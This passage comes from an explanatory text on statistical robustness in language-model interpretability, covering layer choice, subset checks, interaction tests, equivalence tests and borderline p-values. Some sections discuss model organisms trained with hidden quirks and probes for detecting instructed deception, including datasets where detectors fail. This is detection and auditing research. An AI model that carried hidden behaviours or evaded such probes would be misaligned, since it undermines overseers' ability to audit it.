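Yang and colleagues also labelled each region with the layer that predicted it best. One layer always scores highest, even when all 12 are equally good, so a map of the best layers can look organised when it is not. When they resampled the listeners, the best layer stayed the same in about 90% of regions, but the resamples draw on the same people and so repeat much of the same chance variation. The comparison between languages is a better check because it uses different people. The stability of a region's best layer in one language was essentially unrelated to its stability in another, with correlations of 0.001 to 0.022.

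### When the result depends on the layer

Sometimes the layers differ so much that the choice of layer determines the conclusion. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk so that they can test whether interpretability tools find it. One quirk was bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. The team trained this quirk into a 16-layer model in several ways and made sure the resulting models showed it about equally often.

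One tool that Szablewski and colleagues used, the logit lens, translates activations into the words that those activations make the model more likely to produce. They applied it to the difference between each model's activations before and after training, and added up the probability of words related to the quirk.

| Training method | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, as part of the original training | 0.012 | 0.034 |
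| Preference pairs, added later with unrelated data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, added later alone | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, with unrelated data | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example conversations alone | 0.003 | 0.687 |

Training on example conversations alone made the quirk the hardest to find at layer 14 and by far the easiest at layer 15. Two studies that each used only one of these layers would have confidently ranked this training method at opposite extremes. The best layer also varied with the quirk. Steering, which adds the activation difference back into the model while it writes, worked better at the middle layer for a quirk about preferring Italian food and at later layers for one about submarines.

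The main results use the highest score from two or three layers, and the researchers note that the intervals for one of the tools do not account for this selection. With so few layers, the selection inflates scores by less than one standard error on average, which is much smaller than the differences in the table. The larger problem is that someone examining a model for an unknown quirk cannot choose the layer this way. The score measures how well the tool's output matches the quirk, so finding the layer with the highest score requires knowing the quirk already. Choosing the layer on some quirks and scoring the tool on others would give a better estimate of what such a person would find.

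## Checking that an effect survives a change of subset

A result can depend on the words, prompts and models in a study as much as on the layer studied. A researcher who finds that a probe's output correlates with concreteness can repeat the analysis on part of the data, or change one decision in the analysis, to see whether the correlation stays about the same. Researchers usually call both kinds of repeat robustness checks, although they test different things.

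| Check | Example | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting to cleaner items | Only nouns whose raters agreed | Noisy items produced or diluted the effect |
| Stratifying by a variable | Separate estimates for rare and common nouns | The effect depends on frequency, or frequency produced it |
| Leaving one out | Dropping each dataset, template or model in turn | One source carries the result |
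| Resampling | Drawing the nouns again with replacement | The sample is too small to settle the question |
| Changing an analysis choice | Ranks instead of raw values | The result depends on a decision that could have gone the other way |

An effect can hold up under one change of subset but not another. For example, a probe that detects only word length will give similar results when the researcher leaves out templates or models, and the researcher will find the problem only by stratifying by length.

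The researcher should fix the main analysis, the subsets and their cut-offs before looking at the results. "Reliably rated" could mean the most reliably rated half of the nouns or only the top tenth, and someone who tries enough cut-offs may find one that keeps the effect and another that removes it. Leaving out each dataset in turn and resampling at random give the researcher less choice over the subsets. The researcher can add other analyses later if the paper reports all of them. The rule for keeping an item should not depend on how well it fits the hypothesis, since dropping the nouns that a probe predicts badly raises the correlation whatever the probe measures.

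### When the estimate survives and the significance does not

Suppose a probe's output correlates with concreteness at 0.15 across 400 nouns, with a p-value of about 0.003. Among the 100 nouns with the most reliable ratings, the correlation is still 0.15, but the p-value is about 0.14 because the smaller sample widens the confidence interval from [0.05, 0.24] to [−0.05, 0.34]. If the true correlation is 0.15, a sample of 100 nouns gives a significant result only about 32% of the time, so the researcher should have expected to lose significance. The check gives no sign that unreliable ratings produced the effect, but it can't rule out that the effect is much weaker among nouns with reliable ratings.

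Estimates from small subsets also vary by chance. If the researcher drew 100 of the 400 nouns at random, the correlation would fall between about −0.02 and 0.31 in 95% of draws. A correlation of 0.05 among the reliably rated nouns would therefore be within the range expected by chance. The researcher can estimate this range directly, for any statistic, by drawing a thousand random subsets of the same size.

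In large datasets, an effect can remain statistically significant in a subset even after losing most of its strength. If the correlation falls from 0.15 to 0.03 when the test is restricted to 10,000 reliably rated words, the p-value is still about 0.003.

A correlation can also shrink because the subset covers a narrower range. If the full correlation is 0.60 and the ratings in the subset have half the spread, the correlation drops to about 0.35 even though the probe's output still rises by the same amount with each point of concreteness. The regression slope does not shrink in this way when the selection depends only on the ratings, so it is often the better number to compare.

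### Significant in one subset but not in another

Suppose the correlation is 0.25 among 100 rare nouns (p = 0.012) and 0.10 among 100 common nouns (p = 0.32). It is tempting to report that the model encodes concreteness for rare nouns only. But the two p-values compare each correlation with zero, and neither compares the correlations with each other. An interaction test does. For two correlations from separate items, the researcher first transforms each one,

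z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and then divides the difference by its standard error:

(z₁ − z₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

Here the ratio is 0.155 / 0.144, or about 1.08, which gives a p-value of 0.28. The data are compatible with equal correlations but also with quite different ones, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.41.

In a regression, the same test applies to the coefficient on the product of concreteness and an indicator for rare nouns. The regression can also include covariates such as word length and use clustered standard errors. If the subsets share items, as when two models process the same nouns, the test has to account for the pairing.

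Interaction tests need a lot of data. When the data is split into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many items as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

The same mistake can occur with control conditions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a handful of neurons signal when a model will give a false answer. Switching off nine such neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2% (p < 0.001). With random neurons from the same layers switched off instead, accuracy was 48.2%. The p-value shows that switching off the nine neurons had an effect. Showing that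 they matter more than random neurons requires a separate test of the difference between 47.2% and 48.2%.

### Gender and abstraction in 12 models

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* includes most of the checks in the table. It tests whether language models associate abstract words with men. Its main measure is the cosine similarity between a word's vector and a gender axis, which is the average difference between the vectors for five pairs of words such as "man" and "woman". The measure is internal and involves no generated text, although four of the 12 models are built to produce such vectors as their output. For GPT-2, the study uses only the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer.

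The coefficients below are averages over the 12 models for single words. Negative values mean that more concrete words are less masculine.

| Words and controls | Average coefficient | Models with a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All words | −0.085 | 11 |
| Least frequent fifth | −0.127 | 11 |
| Second fifth | −0.096 | 10 |
| Third fifth | −0.071 | 9 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.065 | 8 |
| Most frequent fifth | −0.089 | 9 |
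| Half of the words with the most agreement between raters | −0.115 | 11 |
| All words, controlling for frequency | −0.091 | 10 |
| All words, controlling for length | −0.117 | 10 |

The average stays negative throughout, and it becomes more negative when the ratings are more reliable, as expected if noise had been diluting a real relation. The effect looks strongest among rare words, but the fall from 11 models with a negative effect to 8 does not establish that the effect varies with frequency. A test of that would compare the frequency fifths within each model. The rarest fifth also contains different words in different models, ranging from 2,558 to 7,991 words, because the older models have no vectors for many rare words.

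Controlling for frequency hardly changed the average coefficient because the changes in individual models cancelled out. BERT's coefficient shrank from −0.113 to −0.033, while that of distilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, more than doubled from −0.042 to −0.104. In RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, the sign changed, from −0.026 to 0.019. The claim that frequency does not matter therefore holds for the average but not for several of the models.

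Adding a control can unintentionally change the subset. Ratings of how pleasant, exciting and controllable a word's meaning is exist for only about 13,000 of the 40,000 words. The average coefficient was −0.085 for all words and −0.052 with these controls. Without the controls, it was −0.063 on the same 13,000 words, so about two thirds of the change came from losing words. The study reports this comparison for most of the controls that reduced the sample, and other studies could easily do the same.

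Leaving out one subject area at a time, such as food or communication, and keeping each model's weakest result gave an average correlation of −0.067. Dropping the 10% of words with the most extreme gender scores gave −0.068. This selects on the outcome, which tends to weaken any correlation, so the small drop is not concerning.

Changing the gender axis had much larger effects. In a replication with Dutch word vectors, five pairs chosen in advance gave a correlation of −0.268, and leaving out one pair at a time gave values from −0.339 to −0.148. But the correlation became positive when the axis used only the most obvious pair, the Dutch words for "man" and "woman" (0.239), or when it used pronouns (0.217). The researchers attribute the pronoun result to "zij" meaning both "she" and "they", and the supposedly feminine end of the he/she axis did consist of words such as "we" and "their".

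In a separate behavioural analysis, three language models and two groups of people gave their first word associations for more than 10,000 cues. More abstract cues drew more masculine associations, with average correlations from −0.14 to −0.22 for the models and −0.18 for both groups of people. The researchers scored the associations for gender with the same 12 sets of vectors, so this evidence is not fully independent of the internal measure.

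### Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly

Researchers studying how a model performs a task often discard the prompts it gets wrong, because it did not perform the task on those prompts. This filter can create or hide an association. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions for which it has learned the fact, the wording contains a clue, or both, and 10% of the rest. The table counts the questions of each kind and gives the correlation between having learned the fact and having a clue.

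| Questions | Known, clue | Known, no clue | Unknown, clue | Unknown, no clue | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| First set, correct only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | −0.40 |
| Second set, all | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Second set, correct only | 135 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |

In the first set, knowledge and clues are unrelated, but when the model answers correctly without a clue, it nearly always knew the fact. Among correct answers, a probe for knowledge would therefore seem to detect the absence of clues. In the second set, keeping only correct answers completely removes a strong correlation. Correctness is a collider, a common effect of knowledge and clues, and keeping only correct answers has the same consequences as adjusting for correctness.

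The filter is reasonable for a claim about how a model does the task when it succeeds. It is more of a problem when researchers compare models, because the prompts kept for a stronger model include harder questions. Readers can judge how much the filter matters if a paper reports the share of prompts kept for each model and, where the measure allows it, the result on all prompts.

Cavus and colleagues used a stricter filter, sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or never. They describe the result as cleaner data, but removing the uncertain cases also makes detection easier. Suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.5 with how well the model knows each answer. Its AUROC is about 0.73 when it has to separate the better-known half of the questions from the other half, but about 0.84 when it only has to separate the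 top quarter from the bottom quarter. Gemma's scores of 0.63 to 0.97 on three sets of questions therefore apply only to questions the model always or never gets right. A detector would probably do worse on the rest, where a warning would be useful too.

### Finding the same neurons or the same circuit again

When the result is a set of neurons or connections, researchers can measure its stability with the Jaccard index, the number of members that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no members in common.

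Cavus and colleagues refitted their probe to five resampled versions of each of three datasets. The average similarity index between the selected sets of neurons was 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. The probe's fitting method keeps as few neurons as possible, and when several carry the same information, it chooses among them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron it had left out. The sets for general trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, while the sets for biomedical questions and web searches shared none. But probes trained on any one dataset still beat chance on the other two. The claim that a few neurons can predict false answers therefore survived the change of dataset, but the claim that these particular neurons are responsible did not.

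The overlap of four neurons has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems. The null hypothesis is that neurons are chosen at random from 348,160, which would make even one shared neuron unlikely.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examined how stable EAP-IG, a widely used method for finding circuits, is. EAP-IG estimates how much the model's output would change if the signal along each connection were replaced. It then keeps the highest-scoring connections, adding more until they form a path from input to output. The study applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: the two-names task, the greater-than task, and matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. It changed the prompts in three ways. The error below is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

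| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement from the same set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an index of 0.561 and about 88% at 0.790. The second row directly measures what happens with new prompts, which the resampling in the first row is meant to approximate. A resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, which may account for part of the gap. The second row is therefore probably the better guide to what another researcher would find with new prompts of the same kind, though the study relies on the first row to conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to its data. The paraphrase row covers only two of the three tasks, so its lower error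 is not strictly comparable.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the study tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and intervention, and compared each circuit with the median circuit for the task. On the greater-than task, the index ranged from 0.086 to 1, although six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, so very different circuits matched the model about equally well. On the two-names task, the index fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits gave different answers from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so none of them should have been accepted. They also had only 3 to 12 connections, and a few differing connections lower the index sharply when the sets are small. For example, a circuit of three connections that shares two with a median circuit of six scores only 2/7, or 0.286.

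Stability does not show that a circuit is right. When the researchers intervened on GPT-2 small with random noise, the strongest noise produced circuits that were more stable but matched the model poorly. They recommend that papers report the average index and the variation in error under resampling, and justify their settings.

### Two thousand deception probes

A researcher who varies several analysis choices can measure how much each contributes to the differences between results. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, did this for probes that detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations on factual statements after an instruction to be honest from activations on the same statements after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, tokens and layers, then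 divided the variance in the probes' scores among these choices.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The agreement between two different models is good evidence that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal for probes of this kind. The low figure for layers is less informative, because a share of variance depends on the range of options tried, and in Gemma the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. Adding the first few layers would probably have raised the layer's share. The instruction pairs were much more varied. The researchers used a language model to generate dozens of them, covering deception from white lies to forgery, with some controls about non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, by contrast,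 moving up by a single layer reversed the ranking of training methods.

The same study shows how leaving one dataset out can miss a failure. A probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and dropping any one of them would keep the average between 0.656 and 0.724. But the individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, so on at least one dataset the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Leaving one out tests whether the average depends heavily on a single dataset. Checking whether the probe works on every dataset requires the ten separate scores.

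Natarajan and colleagues raised the average to 0.797 by picking the best instruction pair for each dataset. They chose and scored the pairs on the same data, which inflates the score, as it does for layers. When they chose the best pair on half of each dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice is partly stable. One pair chosen in advance for all ten datasets reached 0.721.

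### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to work out what individual neurons in BERT respond to. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten from each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels had characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

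Pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together within a region tend to share a topic. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they look alike even if the direction means nothing. To test whether a few outlying Quora sentences caused the illusion, the researchers removed the most distant 1% and 10%. The illusion persisted, so the patterns survived a restriction to more typical sentences even though they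 did not hold when the dataset changed.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. In each of the four collections, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed the word's frequency rising or falling steadily along the neuron. 1.9% of pairs did so in all four, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce.

Later studies have drawn on this result. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that promote one particular next word and used prompts from at least two parts of a varied collection. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends confirming explanations on several datasets. It also reports that an explanation can score very well on a mixture of a neuron's top inputs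 and random ones but still have a relatively low F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

Recent work is more favorable to neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. The company Goodfire went further in 2026 and argued that most neurons have a single role. Both are compatible with the 2021 result, which concerned the coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector rather than neurons inside a feed-forward network.

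In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggests repeating the analysis on unusual ones, including nonsense, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreak prompts. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on such texts, and a neuron's role on ordinary documents may not carry over to them.

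## Reporting null, borderline and mixed results

Repeating an analysis on new subsets, layers or models usually produces some non-significant results, which papers often report as "no effect". But a p-value above 0.05 can arise in three situations. The effect may be negligible and the data precise enough to show it, which an equivalence test can establish. The data may be too imprecise to tell, which a calculation of the smallest detectable effect can reveal. Or the method may have been unable to detect the effect at any sample size, for example because the researcher probed the wrong layer, so a positive control is needed to check the method.

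### Showing that an effect is negligible

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, in either direction. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and both must reject at the 0.05 level to support the conclusion that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

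Take a probe whose output correlates with concreteness at 0.01 after adjustment for word length, and a margin of 0.05.

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Equivalence test | Conclusion | Ordinary test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | p = 0.023 | Negligible | p = 0.62 |
| 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.08 | p = 0.16 | Inconclusive | p = 0.80 |

The second row has a higher ordinary p-value but weaker evidence that the effect is negligible, so the ordinary p-value does not measure how well a study supports a null. An effect can also be both significant and negligible. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 is clearly different from zero and clearly inside the margin.

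Researchers should choose the margin for an equivalence test before seeing the results and give a reason for it, because almost any null result will pass if the margin is wide enough. If the true correlation is zero, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05 requires a standard error of about 0.017, which takes roughly 3,400 independent nouns.

Another option is to report a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It can favour the null as well as count against it, but the researcher has to specify which effects the alternative hypothesis predicts. In the first row of the table, if the alternative hypothesis predicts correlations spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the data favour zero by a factor of about 4.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same data favour zero by a factor of about 22.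 A paper that reports a Bayes factor should therefore show how it changes with this choice.

### The smallest effect a study could detect

The smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time. With a standard error of 0.04, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.11. For a plain correlation, it is about 0.43 with 40 nouns and 0.20 with 200. Correcting for multiple tests increases the 2.8, to about 4.0 for a Bonferroni correction over 32 layers.

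This figure shows which effects a null result does not rule out. Some papers instead calculate "observed power" by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. This adds no information because observed power depends only on the p-value. For example, it is always about 50% when p = 0.05.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to exist. If a method misses the effect there, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Experiments on introspection show why the choice of control matters. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added a pattern of activations representing a concept to the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude models, a technique called concept injection. He then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought.

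In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's internal state in some runs, left it alone in others, and asked the model each time whether its computation had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.0015.

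Ferrara also ran two checks on the method. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, using directions it had not been trained on. In two of the models, linear probes detected the change from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The scoring could therefore register a correct report, and at least those two models contained the information needed to make one.

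The fine-tuned model's result does not show that the question would draw out the ability in a model without that training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so the AUROC of its answers had to be exactly 0.5. The model's confidence in that answer did differ between altered and unaltered runs (AUROC 0.647). Constant answers probably also explain the tight bound. If the scores had varied freely, the standard error over 11,216 pairs would normally be about 0.004, too large for a bound of 0.0015. The study is strong evidence about how these models answer this question, but weaker evidence about what they could report if asked differently.

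The wording of a prompt can determine whether a study reports a near-null result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections with a basic prompt. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The blog post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a null result in a much larger model. It applied Lindsey's strict standard, which requires the model to say that it notices an injection, name the concept, do so before its own text could reveal the concept, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had met this standard in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Llama 3.1 405B met it in none of 400 trials, with no false alarms in 80 controls.

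With no successes in 400 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.75%. But the trials covered two concepts, five injection strengths and two prompts, so each combination had only 20 trials and an upper limit of about 14%. Testing only two concepts is a bigger problem, because if introspection worked for one concept in five, two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time.

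The injections did affect Llama, since at high strengths it produced strings of the word "caps", but the author did not run the same code on a model known to pass the test. The post lists compressed model weights, the injection software and the choice of concepts as possible causes of the null. It still concludes that the result refutes the idea that large chat models can generally introspect. That conclusion is too strong until those causes are ruled out.

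### Borderline p-values

A p-value just below 0.05 is weaker evidence than the word "significant" suggests. According to *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a blog post by a psychologist who moved into interpretability, psychology findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with only 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. The figures appear to come from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 103 findings from four projects in the social and behavioural sciences. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* puts the overall rate in large social-science replication projects at around 50%. If the 103 findings divide about evenly between the two groups, each rate is uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way, much less than the 46-point gap between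 them.

Chance alone would make some borderline results fail to replicate. If the true effect equaled the original estimate, a replication with the same sample size would be significant 50% of the time if the original p-value was 0.05, and 80% of the time if it was 0.005. A replication rate of 28% is below that range, so many of the original estimates must have been too high, or the effects absent.

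The distribution of a paper's significant p-values can also help indicate whether its results will replicate. When a study has 80% power, about 26% of significant p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05, whereas 80% do when there is no effect. The blog post reports that papers with more than a third of their significant p-values above 0.01 replicated 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest.

These rates may not apply to interpretability. Its researchers can usually use larger samples, which should make borderline results rarer, but they also have many more layers, heads and settings to search.

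### Collecting more data

For a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, the blog post recommends collecting more data and aiming for 0.001. This is good advice when new prompts take a few minutes of computing, but adding prompts until the result turns significant raises the false positive rate. Someone who tests after every observation, up to 100, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get a false positive about 37% of the time. The post gives this rate as 12%, which is closer to the figure for three or four evenly spaced tests. It also suggests that a cut-off of 0.01 would keep the rate near 5%. By the standard calculation, that holds for about ten tests, but with 100 the rate is about 11%.

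One remedy is to plan the number of tests in advance and use a stricter cut-off for each. With five evenly spaced tests, a cut-off of about 0.016 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Sequential tests, such as the one He and colleagues used for claims about circuit size, let researchers stop at any time.

For most interpretability studies, it is simpler to treat a borderline first result as exploratory and repeat the test on new data alone. The new sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect, because borderline estimates tend to be inflated. For example, a correlation of 0.145 among 200 nouns has a p-value of 0.04. Detecting half that correlation with 90% power requires about 2,000 nouns.

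The extra data must also include more of the units the claim is about, so a claim about models needs data from more models, not just more prompts. Collecting more data does not remove a confound.

### What "marginal" and "trend" hide

Papers often describe a p-value of 0.06 as "marginally significant" or "a trend towards significance". "Trend" suggests that the result would have become significant with more data. But if there is no effect, more data will usually pull the estimate towards zero and raise the p-value. Doubling the sample does so in more than three quarters of cases. In practice, the terms also loosen the cut-off for results that favour the researcher's hypothesis, since hardly anyone describes a p-value of 0.04 as a trend towards non-significance.

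They also leave out the size of the effect, its uncertainty and the number of tests. A more useful sentence would be: "The correlation was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.27, p = 0.06, 200 nouns, one of six planned tests)." A reader can see from the interval that the data are consistent with both no correlation and a moderate one. The discussion should then treat the question as open and not build an explanation on the result.

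If a p-value moves between 0.04 and 0.06 with small changes to the analysis, the blog post recommends collecting more data or treating the finding as fake. Collecting more data is better, because a p-value of 0.06 does not show that an effect is absent.

### Surprisal and the age at which children learn words

*From Exposure to Expectation*, published in August 2026, reports several borderline results carefully. It tested whether surprisal predicts when children learn Spanish nouns. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Because surprisal measures a model's output, a null result would not show that the model's internal activations lack information about when children learn a word, but the statistical problems are the same as for a probe.

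The data covered 225 nouns that children learn between 16 and 30 months of age, according to their parents. Three language models (mGPT, BETO and BERTIN) were used to measure the nouns' surprisal in two kinds of context, a fixed sentence meaning "mom picked up the ___" and up to ten real utterances addressed to children. Children tended to learn less predictable nouns later, and all six surprisal measures correlated with age of learning (0.14 to 0.31, each with p < 0.05).

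Less predictable nouns are also rarer, and a noun's frequency in speech to children had a correlation of −0.59 with age. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variance in age, and no surprisal measure added more than 1.1 percentage points. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Surprisal measure | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | p | p after Holm's correction |
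|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, fixed sentence | 0.070 | −0.04 to 0.18 | 0.214 | 0.80 |
| BETO, fixed sentence | −0.083 | −0.20 to 0.03 | 0.143 | 0.71 |
| BERTIN, fixed sentence | 0.003 | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.955 | 0.96 |
| mGPT, real utterances | −0.041 | −0.15 to 0.07 | 0.463 | 0.93 |
| BETO, real utterances | −0.112 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 0.049 | 0.29 |
| BERTIN, real utterances | −0.071 | −0.18 to 0.04 | 0.201 | 0.80 |

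A second analysis used ranks, which are less sensitive to extreme values. After controlling for frequency and length, mGPT in the fixed sentence had a partial correlation of 0.14 with age (p = 0.032). Correcting for six tests raised the p-value to 0.19. In a third analysis, which kept only the 154 nouns with at least five real utterances, BERTIN came close to significance (p = 0.055).

These three near misses come from different measures and differ in direction. The mGPT result is positive, meaning that less predictable nouns come later, while the BETO and BERTIN results are negative, the reverse of their raw correlations. The three analyses contain 15 tests. If surprisal had no relation to age and the tests were independent, 54% of such studies would have at least one p-value below 0.05. The tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but near misses like these are still unremarkable.

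The null result does not show that the effect is negligible. With standard errors of about 0.056, the smallest detectable coefficient is about 0.16, which corresponds to learning a word about 13 days later for each standard deviation of surprisal. In an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, only the BERTIN measure in the fixed sentence would pass, and all six measures would pass only with a margin above 0.20. The data therefore rule out an effect close in size to that of frequency, whose coefficient was −0.52, but not a modest one.

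A modest effect would matter to some theories, such as the idea that children learn most from words they did not expect. This theory predicts a negative coefficient once frequency is controlled. All three coefficients for real utterances are negative, but they come from the same nouns and utterances, and the rank analysis shows no such pattern, so the evidence for or against the theory is weak.

The study's second experiment is a partial positive control. Surprisal from mGPT predicted how long 45 adults looked at words in Spanish texts, with a coefficient of 0.087 (0.073 to 0.100) after controlling for frequency and length. With only three words of context, the coefficient was still 0.050. The null result is therefore unlikely to be due to short contexts or to mGPT modelling Spanish poorly. The control does not cover BETO or BERTIN, and a model trained mostly on adult text may still poorly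 reflect what a two-year-old expects.

The paper does not claim that surprisal matters more for reading than for learning, because a direct comparison using partial rank correlations gave mixed results. The correlation of 0.20 in reading did not differ significantly from the 0.14 for mGPT in the fixed sentence (p = 0.43), but it did differ from the correlation for mGPT in real utterances (p = 0.021). The paper is a corrected version of one that contained errors in computing surprisal, and it states on its first page that fixing them changed one conclusion.

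### Why counting significant models misleads

Studies of several models often summarise their results as a count, such as "significant in three of ten models". Suppose ten models all encode concreteness equally well, with a true correlation of 0.20, and a researcher tests each on 40 nouns. Each test has 24% power, so only two or three of the results will be significant. Most readers would conclude that the effect does not generalise, although it is identical in every model. Adding models does not help, because only about 24 out of 100 results would be significant, and readers would be even more confident that the effect does not generalise.

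A high count of models with significant results can also mislead. If every model processes the same 40 nouns, a chance quirk in that selection can produce a significant result in many models at once.

It is better to report both the average effect and how much the models differ. Sampling error makes estimates vary even when the true effects are equal, so researchers should subtract its variance from the variance of the estimates. If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20 and each has a standard error of 0.164, the true effects have a standard deviation of about √(0.20² − 0.164²), or 0.11. This assumes independent errors. When models are tested on the same nouns, their errors tend to be positively correlated, and the calculation will understate the real differences.

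### One stable effect and one that changes sign

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* tests whether models represent phrases such as "pick up" as single units. The researchers trained probes to recognise "up" in a model's activations, both as a preposition and inside words such as "cup", then applied them to "up" in verb phrases. A lower probe score means that the activations for "up" are less like those in the training examples, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model stores the phrase as a whole.

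They related the scores to the frequency of the phrase and to its predictability, meaning how likely "up" is to follow the verb. The three smaller models were trained on the same 150 million tokens and differ mainly in size. The table gives the final-layer coefficients with their 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Model | Frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
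| 125 million parameters | −0.76 (−0.92 to −0.59) | −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.07) |
| 350 million parameters | −0.71 (−0.89 to −0.53) | −0.87 (−1.05 to −0.68) |
| 1.3 billion parameters | −0.84 (−0.95 to −0.74) | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| OLMo-3 7B | −0.84 (−0.95 to −0.74) | −2.00 (−2.10 to −1.91) |

The effect of frequency replicates in all four models. The effect of predictability has an interval that excludes zero in three of the four, but in one of those three it has the opposite sign from the other two, so a simple count would hide the disagreement. The precision-weighted average, −0.80, would be no better as a summary because it is close to the estimate for only one model.

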